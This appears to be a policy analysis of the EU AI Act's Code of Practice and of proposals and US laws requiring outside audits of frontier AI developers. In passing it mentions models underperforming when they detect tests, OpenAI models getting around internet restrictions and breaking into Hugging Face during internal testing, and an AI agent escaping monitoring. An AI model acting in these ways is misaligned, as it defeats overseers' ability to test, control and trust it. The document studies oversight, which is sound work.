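The first draft, published in November 2024, came close to the plan that the Spanish presidency had abandoned a year earlier. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes its provision that signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The AI Office or suitable third parties could do the testing and review some of the evidence the provider had collected. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2024), the experts would assess both the risks and whether the measures against them were adequate.

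The Decoder doubted whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models, and pointed out that testers would learn valuable technical secrets. It also noted that the Act allowed the Commission to make a code binding throughout the EU. If the Commission had done so, a voluntary code might have introduced the compulsory outside testing that lawmakers had left out of the Act.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 summarised further objections from model providers. The providers argued that strict requirements were premature because there were few established evaluators, and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not release a model until an outsider had agreed. Other participants insisted that testing before release had to be mandatory.

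As a compromise, the drafters limited outside assessment to risks where the provider could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. For example, a provider might need a government laboratory to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons went beyond public knowledge. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment.

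The drafters also addressed the fear that outside assessment would amount to pre-approval. The AI Office would receive the assessment only when the company released the model, and the company could reject the assessor's recommendations if it recorded its disagreement. This answers the objection well because the assessor had no veto, but it also let a company release a model against the advice of every outsider who had examined it.

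The second draft let a provider avoid outside assessment by deciding that its own evidence was good enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes in the third draft, of March 2025, that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude", but still thought the safeguards as a whole had become considerably weaker since the first draft. Industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

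Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, found the role of external evaluations unclear and warned that the Code might merely legitimise what large American companies already did. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former*. Their objection also matters for outside testing, because a company has no reason to hire an evaluator for a risk it does not assess.

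The final text made outside testing the default and allowed self-assessment alone only as an exception, which was a gain for the groups that wanted mandatory testing. But the drafters also narrowed the outside assessors' task. In the second draft, assessors would have carried out relevant parts of the risk assessment, from identifying risks to weighing the evidence. In the final text, they have to conduct only "model evaluations", which are tests of the model. The drafters also dropped a planned list of assessors recognised by the AI Office. The second draft included notes explaining each change, but the final chapter has none, so it is unclear whether the companies' objections led to the narrower task.

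### What a signatory does under the Safety and Security chapter

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into ten commitments. Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a language model more capable than any it has sold before.

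#### Writing a framework

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages the risks of all its models. The framework sets out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and when it expects them to reach the next level of risk. It also records whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, can influence a decision to release a model.

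The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

#### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must consider four risks:

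- The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could enable the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Samwald and colleagues give discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic processes as examples. The company judges whether the model poses any of these systemic risks, so it has more discretion over them than over the four compulsory ones. It then describes how each identified risk could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, it might describe a criminal group using the model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network.

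#### Testing the model

The company gathers background information, such as reports of past incidents, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the result as a range of probabilities or as a label such as "moderate".

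A model can look safe because testers used it badly, so signatories must try to bring out its full abilities, with at least the skill of the attackers they are worried about. If criminals could give the hospital-hacking model special tools and let it run for days, testing it with single questions and answers would not be enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that a model underperforms because it has detected the test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

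#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

In its framework, the company must divide each of the four compulsory risks into tiers based on measurable model capabilities. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a simulated company network without human help.

The company compares the test results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or the safeguards fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It could filter the model's answers or restrict access to approved customers, but it must then assess the risks again.

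The company sets the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify all three, but the Code sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same results and reach opposite conclusions. A notified body under Annex VII would at least apply requirements the provider had not written.

#### Reporting to the AI Office

By the time it releases the model, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples let officials check the company's interpretation of the results. For example, officials might discover that the model failed a hacking test only because the test software crashed.

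The AI Office does not have to approve the report. If the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly submits an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead. Officials might therefore first see the detailed test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The public may see only a summary, which the company must publish if that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

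#### Updating the report

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained access to new tools or a similar model has caused a serious incident. If the company causes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model. It must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable model is due within a month.

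#### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A company that only suspects its model caused the harm must still report it if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
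| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report must analyse the causes, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed.

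### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

The main rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, is that a signatory must ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk it has identified, in addition to running its own tests. With two exceptions, the rule applies whenever the signatory carries out a full risk assessment, which it must do at least before release.

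#### The exception for similar or safer models

A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design and abilities, which the Code assumes if the model is the signatory's own, and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

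The new model then has to meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick standard tests). The signatory must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

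A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify. The company's new, more capable model probably would not, at least on biology or hacking if its scores there had risen. It could still qualify on manipulation if nothing relevant to that risk had changed, because the signatory compares the models separately for each risk.

This exception saves evaluators from repeating work on models that add little danger. Its weakness is that the signatory makes the comparison, although it must justify the result in the Model Report. The signatory may also disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The chapter does not expressly prevent the signatory from using each version as the reference for the next, so small gains could accumulate over several releases without an outside test.

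#### The exception when the search fails

The other exception applies if the signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also explain the failure in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

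The drafters had a practical reason for this exception, since few organisations can test a leading model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could stop a company from releasing a harmless model. But the text refers to a failure to appoint an evaluator, which might also happen because qualified evaluators turned the work down when the company offered too little time or money. The AI Office would need to know about those negotiations to judge whether the company had made a serious effort.

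### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The signatory appoints the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office in the Model Report. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they receive. Unlike a notified body, which a member state must approve in advance, they do not need prior approval from a public authority.

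Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. But the chapter has no express rule on who pays for the tests required before release. A fee for a single project might fit this definition, while an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent. The drafters set no threshold between these cases.

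If the signatory pays, an evaluator that wants another contract has the same incentive to be lenient as the environmental auditors in Gujarat. Unlike those auditors, it does not have to declare that anyone complies with a limit. It could please the client in less obvious ways, such as choosing easier tests or describing worrying results cautiously.

### What access the evaluators get

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testing teams. These include enough time, computing power and technical support, and relevant information about the training data and earlier tests. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal workings and its "chain of thought", the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer.

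Evaluators may also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards. If the public version refuses to discuss viruses, an evaluator cannot tell from those refusals what the model would reveal to someone who bypassed its safeguards. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

The word "adequate" leaves room for disagreement over how much access is enough. The company must weigh deeper access against the risk of model theft, and may insist on background checks. To help officials judge the result, the company must either describe the access it gave in its Model Report or arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office.

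A separate rule covers research after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on security and disclosure, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The drafters noted in the second draft that few respondents had objected to outside research after release, perhaps because it could not delay a product's release.

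### Whether the evaluators review the company's reasoning

The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, but not to review the company's safety research or its argument for releasing the model. They may see earlier test results only as far as this helps them design and run their own tests. The Code does not require anyone to ask them whether the company identified the right risks, set its risk tiers sensibly or left a large enough safety margin.

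Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a company's new model can plan most stages of an attack on a hospital but fails at the last one. The company concludes that the risk is acceptable because its filters would catch most attackers and few criminals could complete the last stage without the model. The evaluator could test the filters, because the Code's rules on evaluation also cover how well safeguards work. But it would not have to judge the claim about criminals' skills, and might never read it.

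This limit matters because a test rarely settles whether a model is safe enough. Someone has to decide what the result means outside the laboratory, and a company's commercial interest can most easily affect its judgement at this step. The first draft allowed outside experts to review some of the provider's evidence. The second encouraged signatories to have outsiders assess their frameworks and Model Reports as a whole. The final rule on external evaluation contains neither passage.

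The AI Office can do part of this work when it reads the Model Report. The report must explain whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced the decision, and include their available reports as far as confidentiality agreements permit. Officials can then compare the company's conclusion with the outside evidence, though usually only once the model is on the market.

### Internal risk assurance under Commitment 8

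Under the Code, the company is mainly responsible for checking its own methods. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. Managers who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A senior executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors them. A board committee or similar body oversees the arrangement, and someone else gives that body assurance by assessing whether the company's risk management procedures are adequate.

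A company can meet this duty by, for example, giving the assurance role to its head of internal audit, with a team and outside help "as appropriate". For the new language model, the auditor might check whether the testers had 20 days, whether managers changed a tier after seeing the results, and whether anyone followed up a warning from staff. An outside evaluator who received only the model and some documents probably wouldn't discover any of this.

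The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification, and gives companies a checklist. Signatories must describe this division in their frameworks, so the AI Office can at least see who is responsible for checking whom.

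Internal assurance and outside evaluation only partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The internal auditor can examine the company's procedures and decisions but works for the company and reports to its board. The outside evaluator is independent, but the Code only requires it to examine the model. The Code does not require anyone independent of the company to judge its whole case for release.

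The phrase "as appropriate" may give companies less freedom than it seems to. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that a particular company needs a third-party auditor because its internal audit team lacks expertise or independence. But the company first decides what is appropriate. Small and medium-sized companies may instead have their boards review the procedures periodically.

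### The Code's legal effect and the missing standards

The Commission and the AI Board, in which member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission can still find a signatory's tests inadequate.

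In July 2026, the Parliament and Council amended Article 56(6) of the Act, which governs how officials assess codes of practice. The amendment did not give signatories the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, as European Parliament Research confirmed in October 2026.

No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one. It refers providers to the Code as a comparable practical tool. The drafters had described the Code as a possible bridge until a standard was ready, but it may be needed for years. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the first appeared in October 2026. At that pace, a standard for models requested in early 2027 would arrive in mid-2030. Until then, a company that follows every commitment in the Code may still not know whether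 the Commission will be satisfied.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are smaller developers to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

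Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also absent, though this alone does not show that they refused.

A company that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods meet them. It has not committed to using outside evaluators, but if most of its competitors hire them under the Code, it may find it harder to show that testing done only by its own staff reflects the state of the art, as Article 55 requires.

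## The argument over requiring outside assessment of frontier models, 2025 and 2026

A company that signs the Code of Practice must normally bring in outside evaluators, but it chooses them and decides whether their results are good enough to release the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and legislators proposed stricter arrangements for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The proposals differ in what assessors would examine, who would choose and pay them, and what would happen after a bad result.

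### Proposals for reviewing and auditing developers

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) made the most modest proposal in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They suggested that companies voluntarily hire an outside reviewer to check whether staff follow the company's framework for managing severe risks. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by then, but outsiders often could not tell whether staff followed them. An accounting firm might lead the review, with a specialist testing organisation handling the technical questions.

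The simplest version would not affect releases. In the most demanding version, a company that broke its own rules in key areas would delay certain actions until it had corrected the violations. The reviewer would not assess whether the rules were strict enough in either version, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At the second, auditors gather their own evidence over several months, for example by repeating the company's tests of dangerous abilities and confirming that it followed its release rules. The authors concede that the two highest levels, which are meant to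 detect deliberate concealment, are not yet feasible, and they recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a fraud like PIP's.

The company's board would receive the full report, regulators would sometimes receive it, and the public would get a summary. Certification would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Brundage and colleagues did not settle who should pay, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that does not come directly from the audited company. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain business from the proposal.

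Auditors also need to see how developers use their own models. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing a finished model through an API would not reveal weak controls inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that evaluators work inside developers' offices with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

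Two trials suggest this can work on a small scale. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

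In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) set out the most detailed plan for separating assessors from developers. An oversight body would approve the assessors. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from companies, then choose and pay an assessor for each job. Regulators, courts, insurers and customers could act on the findings, which would be "evidence, not verdicts". A company could not pass by withholding information, because the assessor could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

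### Laws and bills in the United States

American states have gone further than the EU in requiring audits of frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The text that Charnock and colleagues quote requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of the developer.

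The same month, the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models themselves for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks the provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by bodies that the Department of Commerce has licensed. California decided in September 2026 to approve qualified assessors but not to require companies to hire them.

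Few of these measures specify what would happen after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most faults an auditor might find would fall far below that threshold.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

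### Whether the notified-body model could carry over

A notified body can issue a useful certificate if the product is settled, the requirements are precise enough for the product to pass or fail, and the body has competent staff and is independent of the manufacturer. All four conditions are hard to meet for frontier models, although some high-risk systems that notified bodies assess under the AI Act present similar difficulties.

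#### A settled object to assess

Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and change the software and safeguards around a model between releases, whereas a boiler design may stay the same for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

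Kalkar and colleagues suggest limiting each finding to a particular version and use. That suits the CV-ranking tool, because an assessor can examine one version in one hiring process. It is less helpful for assessing a model's ability to write malware, because the model has that ability regardless of which product contains it.

A better approach is to assess the parts of the company that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance and security once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for everyday changes. Module H and Annex VII already include company audits like these, which could carry over to frontier developers fairly well, although a lasting certificate for a model could not.

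#### Requirements precise enough to pass or fail

There is no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and noted that developers' own safety claims are often too vague to verify. Assessors would need better tests as well as better criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

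But many useful questions about a developer have clear answers. An auditor can determine whether the company ran every test its framework requires, whether managers released a model after it failed one, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring software. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what assessors can already measure reliably and add requirements as methods improve.

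These checks could begin now, though someone would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some high-risk systems already require this kind of judgment. A notified body examining face recognition software, for example, must decide whether human oversight is adequate, and no harmonised standard yet defines that. Imprecise criteria are therefore a reason to limit what a certificate attests to, but they do little to justify exempting only model developers from outside assessment.

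#### Competent assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. Among non-profits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would assess. Excluding them all could leave too few assessors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly.

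Assessors may also think too much like the people they assess. According to Kalkar and colleagues, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that close social ties between evaluators and developers could create an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators with such ties might examine a familiar danger such as bioweapons thoroughly but neglect harms that their social circle rarely discusses.

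The best reply is that there are few frontier developers. Six companies with ten assessors each would need only sixty people. Organisations could also combine their skills, with an accounting firm checking records while biologists and security experts test the model. Brundage and colleagues think assessors could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels, though not immediately at the highest. Illinois has also allowed well over a year before its first compulsory audits, which gives organisations some time to train people.

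#### Independence from the company assessed

Frontier developers have more power over their assessors than most manufacturers have over theirs. They control access to the next model as well as the money, and without that access an evaluator has little to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

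There are few frontier developers, which makes a shortage of assessors manageable but makes it harder for assessors to stay independent. A notified body that loses one boiler manufacturer as a client can find others, but an evaluator that loses OpenAI may have only a handful of possible clients left. Other professions often hold that no more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees should come from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could always stay below that limit.

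However, manufacturers also choose and pay notified bodies, so EU product law has never fully met this condition. The Gujarat trial showed that assessors can become more honest when someone other than the company being assessed assigns them, pays them and checks their results. Lawmakers could apply those ideas to frontier models and give assessors a legal right of access, so that access does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Legislation could therefore make assessors more independent, but it cannot produce an agreed test for whether a model is safe.

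### Three ways to choose the assessor

| | Private body chosen by the developer | Private body assigned by a regulator or public fund | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | The plan by Kalkar and colleagues | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Who pays | The developer | Developers, through compulsory fees | Taxpayers |
| Main strength | Can begin quickly | The assessor does not need to please the developer to get more work | No commercial interest, and easier access to secret information about weapons |
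| Main weakness | An incentive to be lenient | Needs institutions that do not yet exist | Usually lacks the power to demand access or changes |

A developer that chooses its own assessor can find one that understands its systems and agree on security arrangements quickly, but it can also avoid assessors known to be strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take risky mortgage securities from one credit rating agency to another until they found a top rating, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI developers will shop for assessors in the same way. Standard contracts and public disclosure of fees would help, but an assessor that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

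Assigning assessors to developers addresses that problem directly. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, assessors would submit proposals to the fund, which would compare prices only among assessors with adequate methods and expertise. The developer could object that an assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay for each completed stage of work, whatever the assessor concluded.

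Britain's financial regulator offers a partial precedent, because it can order an expert review of a firm and make the firm pay for it. But building a complete system for AI would take time, because most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet. The fund's officials could themselves come under political or industry pressure.

A public institute can start with existing staff and government knowledge. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But public institutes depend on political support and often cannot match private salaries. They may also hesitate to criticise a company that their government wants to attract.

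These designs can be combined. A public institute could test whether a model helps with weapons, and an assigned private auditor could check the company's records and procedures. For the EU, assigning evaluators to companies would be the clearest improvement on the Code, because signatories can already choose their own and the AI Office has powers that most public institutes lack.

### How far other countries require outside evaluation

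Few of the other countries that Schwab and colleagues studied offer the EU an example of outside assessment to follow. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the laws, bills, strategies and guidance of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count toward both figures because they offer a choice.

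Only six of the 136 are binding law. Two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model, though the paper's summary mentions only the EU. Article 55 does not require an outside tester. Another of the six concerns AI systems built on general-purpose models. The AI Office can now assess those systems itself before they are sold.

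Where governments require independent checks, they usually adapt them from older forms of supervision. The United Arab Emirates' central bank tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Dubai's financial free zone uses a data protection regulator's power to accredit certifiers. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

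Other governments have set up public bodies to evaluate models without creating duties for companies. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues looked at evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions and found that only the European AI Office could act on its results. A public institute elsewhere might find that a model can help plan a cyberattack but have no power to make the developer change it.

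The comparison shows that outside evaluation of frontier models is still unusual, but it counts provisions, so a strict law gets the same weight as a paragraph in a strategy paper. It also omits the Illinois law because its sample excludes the United States.

### Why a provider's own documents may change little

Most of these provisions let companies describe and test their own products. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) builds an economic model to explain why extensive documentation might not make AI much safer.

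In the model, a provider sells an AI system to a business, such as a recruitment company that builds its software around a rented language model. The provider decides how far to open its system to checking and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator can usually punish the provider only if someone produces evidence.

If θ is the probability of harm without any safety work and e is the provider's safety effort, the probability of harm is θ − e. The provider chooses

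e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

until e reaches θ, when no risk remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty and k is the cost of safety work. H stands for the pressure that comes from the provider's own documentation and the customer's monitoring, and Δ for the pressure from independent audits.

The provider documents only as much as customers demand before they buy, because further openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. Once customers have built the system into their work, switching to a competitor becomes expensive. Evidence of a fault is then less useful to them, so they monitor less, H falls, and the provider puts less effort into safety. Its paperwork can still be complete. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance". Independent audits differ because the provider does not control Δ.

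In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without safety work. With high switching costs and no audits, the provider reduces it to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it down to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. An audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough even if switching costs stayed high.

Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real companies. The model also partly assumes the benefit of audits, because it defines independent audits as increasing the provider's expected punishment. An audit that the provider can manipulate would add little to Δ. Other measures, such as reliable incident reports and liability for harm, also increase safety effort in the model. The model therefore supports creating evidence and consequences that providers cannot control. A notified body could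 do this only if it were independent and a regulator acted on its findings.

The model applies to internal control at least as well as it does to frontier models. The maker of the CV-ranking tool also writes its own documentation, and an employer that has trained its staff to use the tool may be reluctant to replace it.

### The objections to compulsory assessment

#### Delay

An audit at the second level that Brundage and colleagues describe takes several months, longer than the average time between releases. If every model had to wait for one, companies would postpone useful products and perhaps safety improvements. Evaluators who work continuously inside a company could avoid much of this delay because they would already know its systems when a new model was ready.

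But an assessment that can never delay a release may find a serious danger too late. Delaying certain actions only after breaches in key areas, an option Homewood and colleagues describe, is a reasonable compromise. Failing to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons could then delay its release, but a missing document would not.

#### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is still small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The time required of senior engineers, managers and lawyers may be a heavier burden. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also warns that giving evaluators more access could strain developers'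 internal capacity.

#### Leaks

Outsiders with deep access could leak a model, its training methods or the weaknesses they find. Homewood and colleagues cite research that identified 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe someone who discovered a fault during a security review and later used it to obtain Capital One's banking data.

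Developers can reduce this risk by vetting assessors, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive material on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote access, although evaluators may also see more secrets by accident.

Publishing the results is also risky, because a report on how an AI agent escaped monitoring could help attackers as well as other developers trying to prevent the same failure. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the missing parts affected its conclusions. This would make it harder for companies to use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings, but the public would still have to trust the evaluator.

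#### False assurance

A weak audit could be worse than none if it makes customers and officials less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Some American measures make this a practical concern. Under a Connecticut pilot programme, companies that pass an assessment can obtain evidence that helps them in civil cases. A federal discussion draft would protect assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove much of the kind of liability that French courts imposed after the PIP breast implant scandal.

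This is the most serious objection, because making audits faster or cheaper would not address it and may make it worse. Narrow public conclusions would help, such as a statement that a company followed its testing procedures. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an oversight body inspect a random sample of completed assessments and suspend assessors with serious or repeated failings from taking on new work.

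#### Advantage to large firms

Fixed costs would again burden small companies most. A start-up might abandon a product that Google could afford to have audited. Lawmakers can limit this by covering only the largest developers, as Illinois does, or by basing fees on company size.

When audits are voluntary, careful companies pay for them, while less careful competitors save the money and can make similar claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider wide participation important. Requiring audits of every company above a threshold would remove the advantage of skipping them, but a company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, even if its model was nearly as capable.

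## The 2026 amendments to third-party assessment

The EU postponed its compulsory assessments of high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, while American states were introducing compulsory audits of frontier developers. The European Parliament and Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. The regulation's footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, although European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption.

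Besides moving dates, the amendments changed how assessors qualify and what they must examine in products that contain AI. They also made the AI Office responsible for assessing a small group of systems before they are sold.

### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council wrote that compliance had become more expensive than they expected because standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up authorities and national arrangements for conformity assessment. They did not name those member states or give their number.

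In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, examined the working drafts of January 2026. Only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The drafts on risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity had not. To save time, CEN and CENELEC planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026 and were still working on the drafts in late October.

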